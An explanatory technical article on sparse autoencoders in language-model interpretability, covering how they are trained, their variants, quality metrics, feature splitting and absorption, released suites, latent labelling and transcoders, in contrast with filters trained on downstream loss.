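# Sparse autoencoders and how they differ from filters trained on downstream loss

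## Inserting a trained module into a language model

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to split a language model's internal activity into many separate parts, in the hope that each part stands for something a person can name. Researchers use it to study what a model computes, and some also use it to change what the model does. A more direct way to change a model's behaviour is to insert a small module between two of its layers and train that module based on how it affects the model's output. The two methods are easy to confuse because both leave the model's weights unchanged and work on the same internal vectors. They differ mainly in their loss, the number that training minimizes.

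### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

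Nine words and a colon make about ten tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and from then on carries ten vectors, one per position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between positions, always from earlier ones to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons.

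Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector they receive. If h is the vector that reaches a layer at some position, the layer computes h′ = h + A, where A is the output of attention, and then h″ = h′ + F(h′), where F is the feed-forward network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name residual stream for this running total, which at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token, and it means the state of the residual stream there unless something else is specified.

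The stream has the same width at every layer, ranging from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so a short sentence of ten tokens would produce 320 activation vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The model predicts the next token using only the logits at the last position. In the Dallas sentence, that position holds the word "is", which has nothing to do with Texas, so attention has to bring in the information the model uses to answer from earlier positions.

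The logit lens applies the unembedding at a middle layer instead of after the last one. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains, this gives the prediction the model would make if no later layer added anything. The tuned lens first learns a small correction for each layer, which makes the predictions better calibrated. The fact that these predictions make sense at all suggests that the residual stream at middle layers already holds something like a draft of the output.

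Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation for the Dallas sentence in a substitute model whose units are easier to interpret than neurons. They found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. In the real model, they then suppressed the features for Texas and switched on the ones for California, which they had collected by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate Texas step, although the model also seems to use a shortcut. They say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

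Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the next-token loss, averaged over an enormous amount of text. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Austin", the loss is 0.22 if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 0.1.

The next-token loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the actual next token at each position. KL divergence compares two models' full distributions. It is the average difference between the log-probabilities they give each token in the vocabulary, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the next token is "Austin", and an edit to the model leaves its probability at 0.8 but moves the remaining 0.2 from sensible alternatives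 to nonsense. The next-token loss stays the same, but the KL divergence from the original model rises above zero.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

There is little reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Individual neurons are more promising, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so the same kind of rotation would change the model's behavior. If a model represents features (properties of the input or of the computation), it might well give each its own neuron.

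A neuron sometimes responds to a single thing, but often it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things with no apparent connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small model with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text, so a researcher learns rather little from knowing that it is active.

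The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space, with the directions nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this effect in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more of them, with some interference between them.

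Suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully active, each of its two neighbours also seems to be active at 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. A network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which removes the false signals and leaves the true one weaker but still present. This fails when two features are active at once and a third lies between them. The third reads 0.62 and stays positive after the subtraction, while interference reduces the two active features to 0.19 each, so they are set to zero. The scheme therefore works if such coincidences are uncommon. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles, and the interference between any two of them can be much smaller.

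There is also reason to think that models are short of room in the residual stream. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated in their 2021 paper that, halfway through a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another hundred have yet to use it.

None of this proves that large models work this way. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much carries over from their toy networks to real ones. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues showed this with a network that has one neuron, either on or off, and four features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token correctly and otherwise has to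 guess among three tokens, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is about 0.7. Training on next-token loss therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. In 2026, some researchers argued that superposition may not be the cause of polysemantic neurons.

The superposition hypothesis is the reason sparse autoencoders look for more directions than the activation space has dimensions. A module trained on the model's output does not depend on this hypothesis. It only needs to change the activations in some way that leads to the wanted text, whatever the activations mean. Superposition may still affect it, because if features do overlap, pushing the activations along one feature's direction also disturbs neighbouring features.

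### A frozen model with a module inside it

Both methods start with a trained model and freeze its weights. The experimenter picks a layer and runs the model on some text up to that layer. The module takes the activation h at each position and returns a vector of the same width, m(h). The remaining layers then run on m(h) instead of h.

A module that returns its input unchanged has no effect on the model's behavior. If it instead returns the same vector every time, the layers above it receive no information about the text, because that information can only reach them through the module. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel that carries information between the parts of a standard transformer across layers and positions. Useful modules fall between these two extremes.

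A common design adds a vector s to the stream, so that m(h) = h + s. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) does this at a single middle layer, on the grounds that the later layers can then integrate the signal coherently before the model picks its next token. The vector affects the logits both directly and through the later layers. The direct effect arises because the last step from stream to logits is a matrix multiplication, leaving aside a normalisation step. The logits are therefore a sum of each component's contribution (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*), and s adds one more term. The later layers also respond to s as they would to anything else in the stream. A vector added at the position of "Dallas" can reach the answer only through these layers, when attention carries its effects to "is". This indirect effect is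 also harder to predict, because the later layers may never have received such an activation during training.

Within this set-up, two things vary: the form of the module and the loss that trains it.

An inserted module can be very small. In GPT-2, an older open model whose stream has 768 dimensions, an added vector is 768 numbers. Other small modules multiply parts of the activation by learned factors or pass it through a narrow matrix. Sparse autoencoders are far bigger. Those used for GPT-2 in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 latents (the units of the hidden layer), or some 50 million weights at a single layer. The autoencoder's copy of the activation can replace the original, but then any errors in the copy pass to the layers above. That study instead left the original activation in place and subtracted only what a few chosen latents contributed,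 so the parts that the autoencoder fails to reproduce stayed in the stream.

A module can be trained on a loss computed at its own layer or at the model's output. A sparse autoencoder normally learns from a reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy, together with some pressure to use few latents at a time. Everything needed to compute this is available at the layer itself, so the rest of the model does not have to run. A downstream loss is any loss computed at the model's output after a module has been inserted at an earlier layer, such as next-token loss or KL divergence. This requires running the whole model, then passing the training signal back from the output through the frozen layers to the module. The frozen layers above the module still determine how a small change in m(h) would alter the loss, but only the module's weights are updated.

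Form and loss combine fairly freely:

| Form of the module | Worked out from activations at the layer | Trained on a loss at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder with many latents | Sparse autoencoder | End-to-end sparse autoencoder |
| One vector, a set of factors or a small matrix | Steering vector computed from activations | Filter |

A filter is a small module that rewrites activations as they pass through the model. It learns from a downstream loss, usually next-token loss on text that shows the wanted behaviour, while the model's own weights stay fixed. An end-to-end sparse autoencoder also learns from the model's output, but it is trained to preserve what the model already does, whereas a filter is usually trained to produce something new. Steering vectors, in the bottom left of the table, are often confused with filters. Researchers often make one by running the model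 on two contrasting prompts and subtracting one activation from the other. The resulting vector may be the same size as a filter, with 768 numbers, and go into the same place, but it isn't trained on a loss at the output.

"Filter" is not a standard term. Papers use terms like trained steering vectors, adapters, representation fine-tuning or learned masks. Some of these also cover other things (many adapters modify the model's weights, for instance), so it helps to check what a given paper trained and on which loss. Filters in this sense are also unrelated to filtering training data, where developers remove unwanted documents before training a model.

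### Describing a model and changing it

Work of this kind aims to describe what a model does or to change it. Papers often pursue both aims at once, although the two are less closely related than one might think. *ReSAE* (2026), which proposes a variant of the sparse autoencoder, describes the goal of interpretability as finding out what a model represents and making interventions on those representations reliable.

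Describing a model properly involves changing it. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) examines which components make "Italy" a more likely completion than "France" for the prompt "Rome is in". It counts a component as influential only if intervening on it meaningfully changes the model's behaviour. The swap of Texas for California was an intervention of this kind, and the resulting wrong answer about the capital of Texas was of interest because the description had predicted it.

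Someone could instead train a filter to make the model output "Sacramento", but they would learn much less about the model. The filter might replace the Texas step, or it might raise the logit for "Sacramento" whenever a sentence asks for a capital. Both would give the same result on the Dallas sentence, and because the filter was trained to produce that result, getting it doesn't show which of the two the filter learned. Bricken and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoder training doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output, so that effect can be used afterwards to check the features. For the same reason, nothing in the training ensures that a feature with a clear meaning is also useful for changing the model's behaviour.

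The informative tests of the filter use sentences outside its training text. If the filter replaced the Texas step, the model should now give an answer about California when asked who governs the state containing Dallas. If the filter only learned to favour one word, the answer to that question should not change, and the model may well answer "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of France.

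## Training a sparse autoencoder on activations

A sparse autoencoder is trained on the activations that a model produces while it reads ordinary text, so nobody has to choose a wanted behaviour or write examples of it. The experimenter chooses a place in the model, collects activations there, decides how many latents to use and how many may be active at once, trains the autoencoder, and checks how closely its reconstructions match the original activations.

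### Collecting the activations

An autoencoder is normally trained on activations from one site in one layer. The site is usually the residual stream after the feed-forward network, but it can also be the output of attention or of the feed-forward network, before that output is added to the stream. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used the residual stream five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small. They reasoned that a layer near the end should hold many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

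An imperfect copy does more damage at some sites than at others. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained autoencoders at all three sites in Google's Gemma 2 models. The relative size of the errors was roughly the same at each site, but errors in the residual stream harmed the models' predictions more. They guess that this is because any one attention or feed-forward output is only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in it is small compared with everything the later layers receive.

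The experimenter collects the data by running the model on text similar to its training text and recording one activation per token, leaving out the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a sequence. Eight billion activations from a single site in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 take up about 100 tebibytes, but Lieberum and colleagues found it at least ten times cheaper to store activations for 10 to 100 days than to regenerate them.

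Activations from the same document resemble one another, so a batch of consecutive tokens would be a poor sample of the dataset. Lieberum and colleagues therefore shuffled their activations in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would make little difference but did not check.

They also multiplied all activations at a site by one constant, so that the average squared length was 1. Raw activations can differ in length by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so without this step the same training settings would have different effects at each. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) also discarded activations of extreme length, most of which came from the first token of a sequence. Because the reconstruction loss squares the errors, a few such outliers could otherwise dominate it.

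### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let h be an activation with n dimensions, and let the autoencoder have M latents, with M much larger than n. The standard design computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. W_enc has one row of n numbers for each latent. The encoder multiplies each row by the activation, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The sum is large if the activation points the same way as the row. The encoder then adds the latent's entry in b_enc. A negative entry keeps the latent off unless the match is strong. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The result, f, is a list of M latent activations, most of them zero if training has gone well.

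The second line is the decoder. W_dec has one column of n numbers for each latent, called its decoder direction, and together these directions form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. It also adds the same vector, b_dec, to every copy, so the latents only have to account for the difference between h and b_dec. The error term is h − ĥ, the difference between the original activation and its copy.

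In the original recipe, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over the activations in each batch. The first part is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the latent activations (their L1 norm) and multiplies the sum by a number λ that the experimenter sets. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse copies.

Training could lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. If it doubled the length of a decoder direction and halved the latent's activation, the copy would stay the same but that latent's penalty would halve. The usual fix is to reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes another fix, which lets the lengths vary but multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its direction when computing the penalty. Anthropic's researchers believed this was their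 most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Take three latents with decoder directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), ignore the biases, and suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6). There are two simple ways to copy it exactly:

| Code | Copy | L1 norm | Penalty at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 of A and 1.6 of B | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | 0.28 |
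| 2 of C | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Both codes give zero reconstruction loss, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for C. Mixtures fall in between. For example, 1 unit of C with 0.6 of A and 0.8 of B has an L1 norm of 2.4.

The loss would be lower with C even if A and B represented unrelated properties of the text, so training tends to create a latent like C if the combination is common enough to justify one. Toy models do learn such spurious combinations of independent features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem whether full-sized autoencoders also learn them, and how to prevent it.

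### Shrinkage and how to avoid it

C alone can copy the activation perfectly at strength 2, but training would settle on a slightly lower strength. With C at strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + 0.1a. Its slope, −2(2 − a) + 0.1, is zero at a = 1.95. The loss there is 0.1975, slightly below the 0.2 of the perfect copy, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises.

This effect is called shrinkage. With a single active latent, the amount lost is λ/2 whatever the true value, so weak activations lose the largest share and anything below λ/2 disappears. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a more severe example, in which λ is 1 and a true value of 1 comes out as one half. Scaling the activations back up after training only partly helps, because the penalty may also have distorted the directions the autoencoder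 learned.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the problem to the encoder's two tasks, deciding which latents are active and estimating how strong each one is. The first needs some pressure towards sparsity, but the same pressure only makes the estimates worse. In their gated autoencoder, a gate turns each latent on or off, a separate calculation gives its strength, and the penalty applies only to the gate. Both calculations use the same encoder directions, up to a scaling factor, so the autoencoder has few extra weights.

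Training can't adjust an on-off switch directly, because a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't flip it. The penalty therefore applies to the positive numbers that go into the gate. An extra loss term requires those numbers to reconstruct the activations well by themselves, so that the gate learns to detect useful latents. This increases the compute for each training step by up to 50%. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as the original design to reconstruct activations similarly well.

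Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction loss alone. The experimenter chooses k directly instead of searching for the λ that produces the right number of active latents.

In the example above, suppose the encoder's rows equal the decoder directions. The encoder gives A a value of 1.2, B 1.6 and C 2.0. With a plain ReLU and no biases, all three would be active and the copy would be (2.4, 3.2), which is twice as long as the original. Biases of −1.7 would turn off A and B but also cut C to 0.3. The original design can avoid this by learning encoder rows that differ from the decoder directions, but TopK with k = 1 keeps only C, at 2.0, so the copy is exact.

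A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or the key word of a sentence. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest values across a whole batch. With 4,096 tokens and an average of 50 latents per token, it keeps the top 204,800 values, however they are distributed among the tokens. Whether a latent is active on a token then depends on the other texts in the batch, which is awkward after training. McDougall and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to convert the trained autoencoder to one with a fixed threshold for each latent.

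JumpReLU autoencoders learn such thresholds from the start. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a value below it becomes zero. In the example, a threshold of 1.7 would remove A and B and leave C at 2.0. The loss is

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active latents. A latent costs the same at 1.95 as at 2, so there is no reason to shrink it.

Like a gate, a count doesn't change when a threshold moves very slightly, so training uses the values in a narrow band around the threshold to estimate the effect of moving it. If the band is too wide, the estimates are biased and the copies are less accurate, and if it is too narrow, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the autoencoder never becomes sparse. McDougall and colleagues also made the penalty grow with the squared distance from a target number of latents, which gives JumpReLU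 much of TopK's convenience.

The differences between the newer versions are fairly small. Gao and colleagues found TopK clearly better than plain ReLU but comparable to the gated design. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because earlier tests showed a slight improvement over both TopK and the gated design. A gated autoencoder with shared directions is mathematically equivalent to one with a JumpReLU, although the two train differently.

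### Width, training time and dead latents

An autoencoder's width is its number of latents. Most of the autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* are 16 times as wide as the residual stream. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so an autoencoder for one layer has about 80,000 latents and over 800 million weights. The model has 64 layers, so a full set of autoencoders at one level of sparsity has roughly twice as many weights as the model itself.

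Each training step takes a batch of activations, often 4,096. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per step for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's older TPU chips. At that speed, a run over 8 billion activations takes about a day, not counting the time to produce the activations. Total compute grows quickly because each layer, site, width and level of sparsity needs a separate run.

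Some latents stop being active during training and never recover. A latent that is off has no effect on the reconstruction, so the loss provides no gradient for its weights, and if it is off on every activation, the ordinary loss cannot revive it. A latent is usually called dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Dead latents waste computation and can leave an autoencoder effectively much narrower than its nominal width. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without preventive measures, and they mention an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

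Gao and colleagues found two ways to reduce the number of dead latents. They started training with each latent's encoder row equal to its decoder direction, and they added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents have missed. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in their largest autoencoder were dead. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same loss term and reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all cases. Anthropic got below 1% without that term, with a recipe that raises the sparsity penalty from zero to full strength over the first 5% of training.

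Latents that are active on a large share of tokens are also a problem, because their activity gives little information about any one token. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty for such latents, and none of the latents in their residual-stream autoencoders were active on more than 10% of tokens.

### Reading the quality figures

Reports on a trained autoencoder nearly always give three figures. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Normalised error is the reconstruction loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average activation, so 0 means a perfect reconstruction and 1 means no improvement over that average. Some papers give the variance explained, which is 1 minus the normalised error. The increase in next-token loss measures how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation at every position. An increase of 0.1 means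 the probability of the actual next token falls by about 10% on a typical token.

None of the three means much alone, because an autoencoder can always reconstruct activations more accurately by using more latents. Anthropic's figures for the residual stream of a four-layer model show this trade-off across three autoencoders that each have 131,072 latents and differ only in λ.

| λ | L0 | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
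|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 0.10 | 96% |
| 5 | 33 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.25 | 84% |

The last column also shows the effect on next-token loss, but relative to the increase caused by replacing the activation with zeros. If the model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 12 with zeros and is 3.2 with the copy, the autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.2/9, or about 98%, of the loss.

This percentage can make even a poor copy of the activations look good, because the baseline, zeroing the residual stream, removes everything the model has computed up to that point. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet they estimated that GPT-4 with that autoencoder inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The increase in loss is safer to compare, and the equivalent training compute gives a better idea of how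 much worse the model's predictions have become.

Differences in how researchers define the figure may also explain some conflicting results. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of attention outputs did the most harm in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, whereas copies of the residual stream did the most harm in Gemma 2. The paper describes its measure as how much of the model's performance can be recovered. If the measure compares the copies with zeros, it would favour the residual stream, where zeros do the most harm. Differences in the models and training recipes could also explain the results.

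Normalised error and next-token loss don't always change together. When He and colleagues doubled the target from 80 to 160 active latents, the error hardly changed but the model's predictions improved. Small differences in L0 don't mean much either. In some cases, Anthropic found that training for twice as long with half as many latents cut L0 by 30% while changing the error by less than 1%.

Good figures also don't guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent per token. In the two-dimensional example, it would have one latent for every direction around the circle. L0 would be 1 and the error zero, but the dictionary would contain nothing beyond the activations themselves. Lieberum and colleagues say there is no consensus on how to measure an autoencoder's quality.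 They computed most of their own figures on the same kind of text they trained on, so their results may not hold for other text, such as conversations with a chatbot.

### Splitting and absorption

Two further problems are hard to see in these figures but show up when someone inspects the latents. The first is feature splitting, which appears when one compares autoencoders of different widths. A narrow autoencoder might have one latent for Korean text, where a wider one has separate latents for Korean news, song lyrics and addresses. Lieberum and colleagues released autoencoders of seven widths, from 16,000 latents to a million, for one layer of the smallest Gemma 2 so that others could study this.

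The finer categories produced by splitting may be real, so splitting isn't obviously a mistake. But the number of latents then depends on the chosen width as much as on anything in the model, and a researcher who wants to find or change everything to do with Korean may have to identify many latents. A wider autoencoder also picks up some features that a narrower one misses completely.

Feature absorption happens when a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some of the inputs where the general one applies. Using the three directions from earlier, suppose A stands for "somewhere in Texas" and B for whatever is particular to Dallas. If we ignore what is particular to Houston, the activation for "Houston" is (1.2, 0), which the autoencoder codes as 1.2 of A. The activation for "Dallas" is (1.2, 1.6). A person would probably want A and B to be active, but the code with the lowest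 sparsity penalty is 2 of C, which contains both. The latent for Texas is then active on "Houston" but not on "Dallas".

The copy still contains the information about Texas, so the reconstruction loss does not rise, and L0 is lower than it would be with A and B. Absorption matters a great deal to anyone who uses latents as detectors, because a latent can appear correct in every example that activates it and still miss obvious cases. Finding the missed cases requires checking the latent against a list of cases in which it should be active.

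Greater width may make both problems worse. He and colleagues found that, at the same L0, autoencoders with 65,000 latents on attention outputs gave less stable results across layers than those with 16,000. They suggest splitting and absorption as possible causes but did not test this.

Matryoshka training is meant to reduce absorption. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains nested groups of them, from a small first group up to the full dictionary, to each reconstruct the activation on their own. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups. Suppose A is in the smallest group while B and C are only in the largest. If A is inactive on "Dallas", the smallest group's error is 1.2² + 1.6² = 4. If A is active at 1.2, the error is 1.6² = 2.56, which is 1.44 lower. Using A and B instead of C in the full dictionary adds only 0.08 to the penalty when λ is 0.1, so training strongly favors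 keeping the general latent active wherever it applies.

McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training and found that the early latents were active much more often than the later ones, as one would expect if the early latents were more general. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), credits the method with fixing certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope. McDougall and colleagues consider it an open question whether the method also helps with splitting.

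### Scaling up

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They also trained many smaller ones to see how the error depends on the number of latents n and the number active k. For GPT-4, the normalised error fitted the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first part falls as the autoencoder gets wider, but the second doesn't depend on width. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million, and no width would bring it below 0.20. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a floor. One possibility they raise is that activations contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can't compress.

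Wider autoencoders also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the autoencoder's width, so doubling the width takes about 1.6 times as many tokens. Each step also takes about twice as much computation, so the total computation roughly triples. Larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

Few researchers can pay for this, so most work with autoencoders that companies have released. The main suites are:

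| Suite | Models and layers | Sites | Widths | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | Gemma 2: every layer of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward (27B: residual stream only) | 16,000 to 1 million | Several levels |
| Gemma Scope 2 (McDougall and colleagues) | Gemma 3: every layer of five models, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward | 16,000 and 256,000 at every layer; up to 1 million at four layers | 10 to 150 |
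| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5: every layer of seven models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (He and colleagues) | Qwen3: every layer of 1.7B and 4B, first nine layers of 8B | Residual stream, attention, feed-forward (8B: residual stream only) | 16,000 and 65,000 | 80 or 160 |

For the first Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained the narrowest autoencoders on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion and nearly all the rest on 8 billion. Training runs by He and colleagues used 5 to 9 billion tokens, depending on the model. McDougall and colleagues give no token counts for Gemma Scope 2, but they say they largely kept the earlier training method, so their counts are probably similar.

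Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights, although this includes related tools that span several layers. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started with the autoencoders they had trained on the base models and trained them further on conversations with replies written by the chat models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, also lists autoencoders for several newer models, including Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and gpt-oss.

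A narrower autoencoder may be a better choice than the widest one in a suite. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the set for the 4-billion-parameter chat model, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents with 30 to 60 active per token, although versions with a million latents are available.

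## Reading the features and testing whether they can be trusted

A newly trained sparse autoencoder has many latents, identified only by number. A researcher has to work out what each one responds to and check whether that interpretation holds on text nobody has looked at yet.

### How a latent gets a name

To interpret a latent, researchers usually start by running the model on a large sample of text, recording the latent's value at every token, and reading the passages around the highest values. Neuronpedia does this for an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents at one layer of Qwen3-32B, using 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each. That is about 2.1 million tokens, so a latent that is active on one token in a million will have only about two examples.

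A latent looks most interpretable in the examples that activate it most strongly, so Bricken and colleagues also sampled passages from the middle and bottom of the activation range. One latent in their small model responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. That share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active, so "Arabic script" describes its strong activations well but its weak ones poorly.

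The name is also inaccurate because the latent misses some Arabic text. In some passages it was inactive on the Arabic definite article, "al-", where a different latent was active instead. Someone using the first latent to detect Arabic would miss those tokens, for much the same reason that absorption causes latents to miss obvious cases.

A researcher can also check how the latent affects the output. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix shows how much one unit of the latent directly raises the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The tokens whose logits the Arabic latent raises most are pieces of Arabic text, which supports its name. This check is less informative in a deep model, where much of a latent's effect is indirect, so the top tokens may look meaningless even if the latent has a clear role.

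Sparse autoencoders can have millions of latents, too many for people to name by hand, so researchers have a language model write most of the names. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), introduced the procedure for neurons. One model reads passages with the neuron's activations marked and writes a short description. Another model reads only the description and some new passages, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token. The score is based on the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A version that takes less compute gives the second model a mixture of passages and has it pick the ones that activate the latent.

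These scores depend heavily on the choice of passages. The description "Arabic script" will score almost perfectly if the test mixes passages that strongly activate the Arabic latent with random English text, but it will score badly if the passages activate the latent only weakly. A published score therefore means little unless the reader knows which range of activations was tested.

Sometimes the labelling procedure produces no usable name. In the Qwen3-32B set on Neuronpedia, a small Google model labelled latent number 52,000 "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". The latent may respond to several unrelated things, or to something that the passages activating it share and the labelling model missed. The only way to find out is to read examples from the whole range of activation strengths, guess what they have in common and test that guess on new text.

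### What named latents are good for

The simplest use of a sparse autoencoder is to catalogue a model's features. Bricken and colleagues split the 512 neurons of their small model into more than 4,000 latents, most of which they could describe. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One of these latents is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder learned only from text.

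Other latents in that catalogue respond to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these latents. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, so having that representation doesn't mean that the model lies.

A catalogue lists features but doesn't show how one leads to another. For that, researchers mostly use transcoders, which imitate a feed-forward network instead of copying an activation. If x is the vector that the network F reads, a transcoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and trains to minimise

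‖F(x) − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖²

together with some pressure towards sparsity. Each latent reads one direction in the network's input and writes another direction to its output, so it stands for a small piece of what the layer does. A sparse autoencoder's latents only describe the state of the stream at one point.

Transcoders make it easy to calculate how latents in different layers affect each other. Suppose a latent for Texas has an activation of 2, and the dot product of its decoder direction with the encoder row of a later latent is 0.4. The Texas latent then adds 0.8 to the later latent's input through the residual stream, if we ignore normalisation. Repeating this for every pair of active latents, with the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run, gives a graph of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced the path from Dallas to Austin with a version in which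 each latent can write to all later layers.

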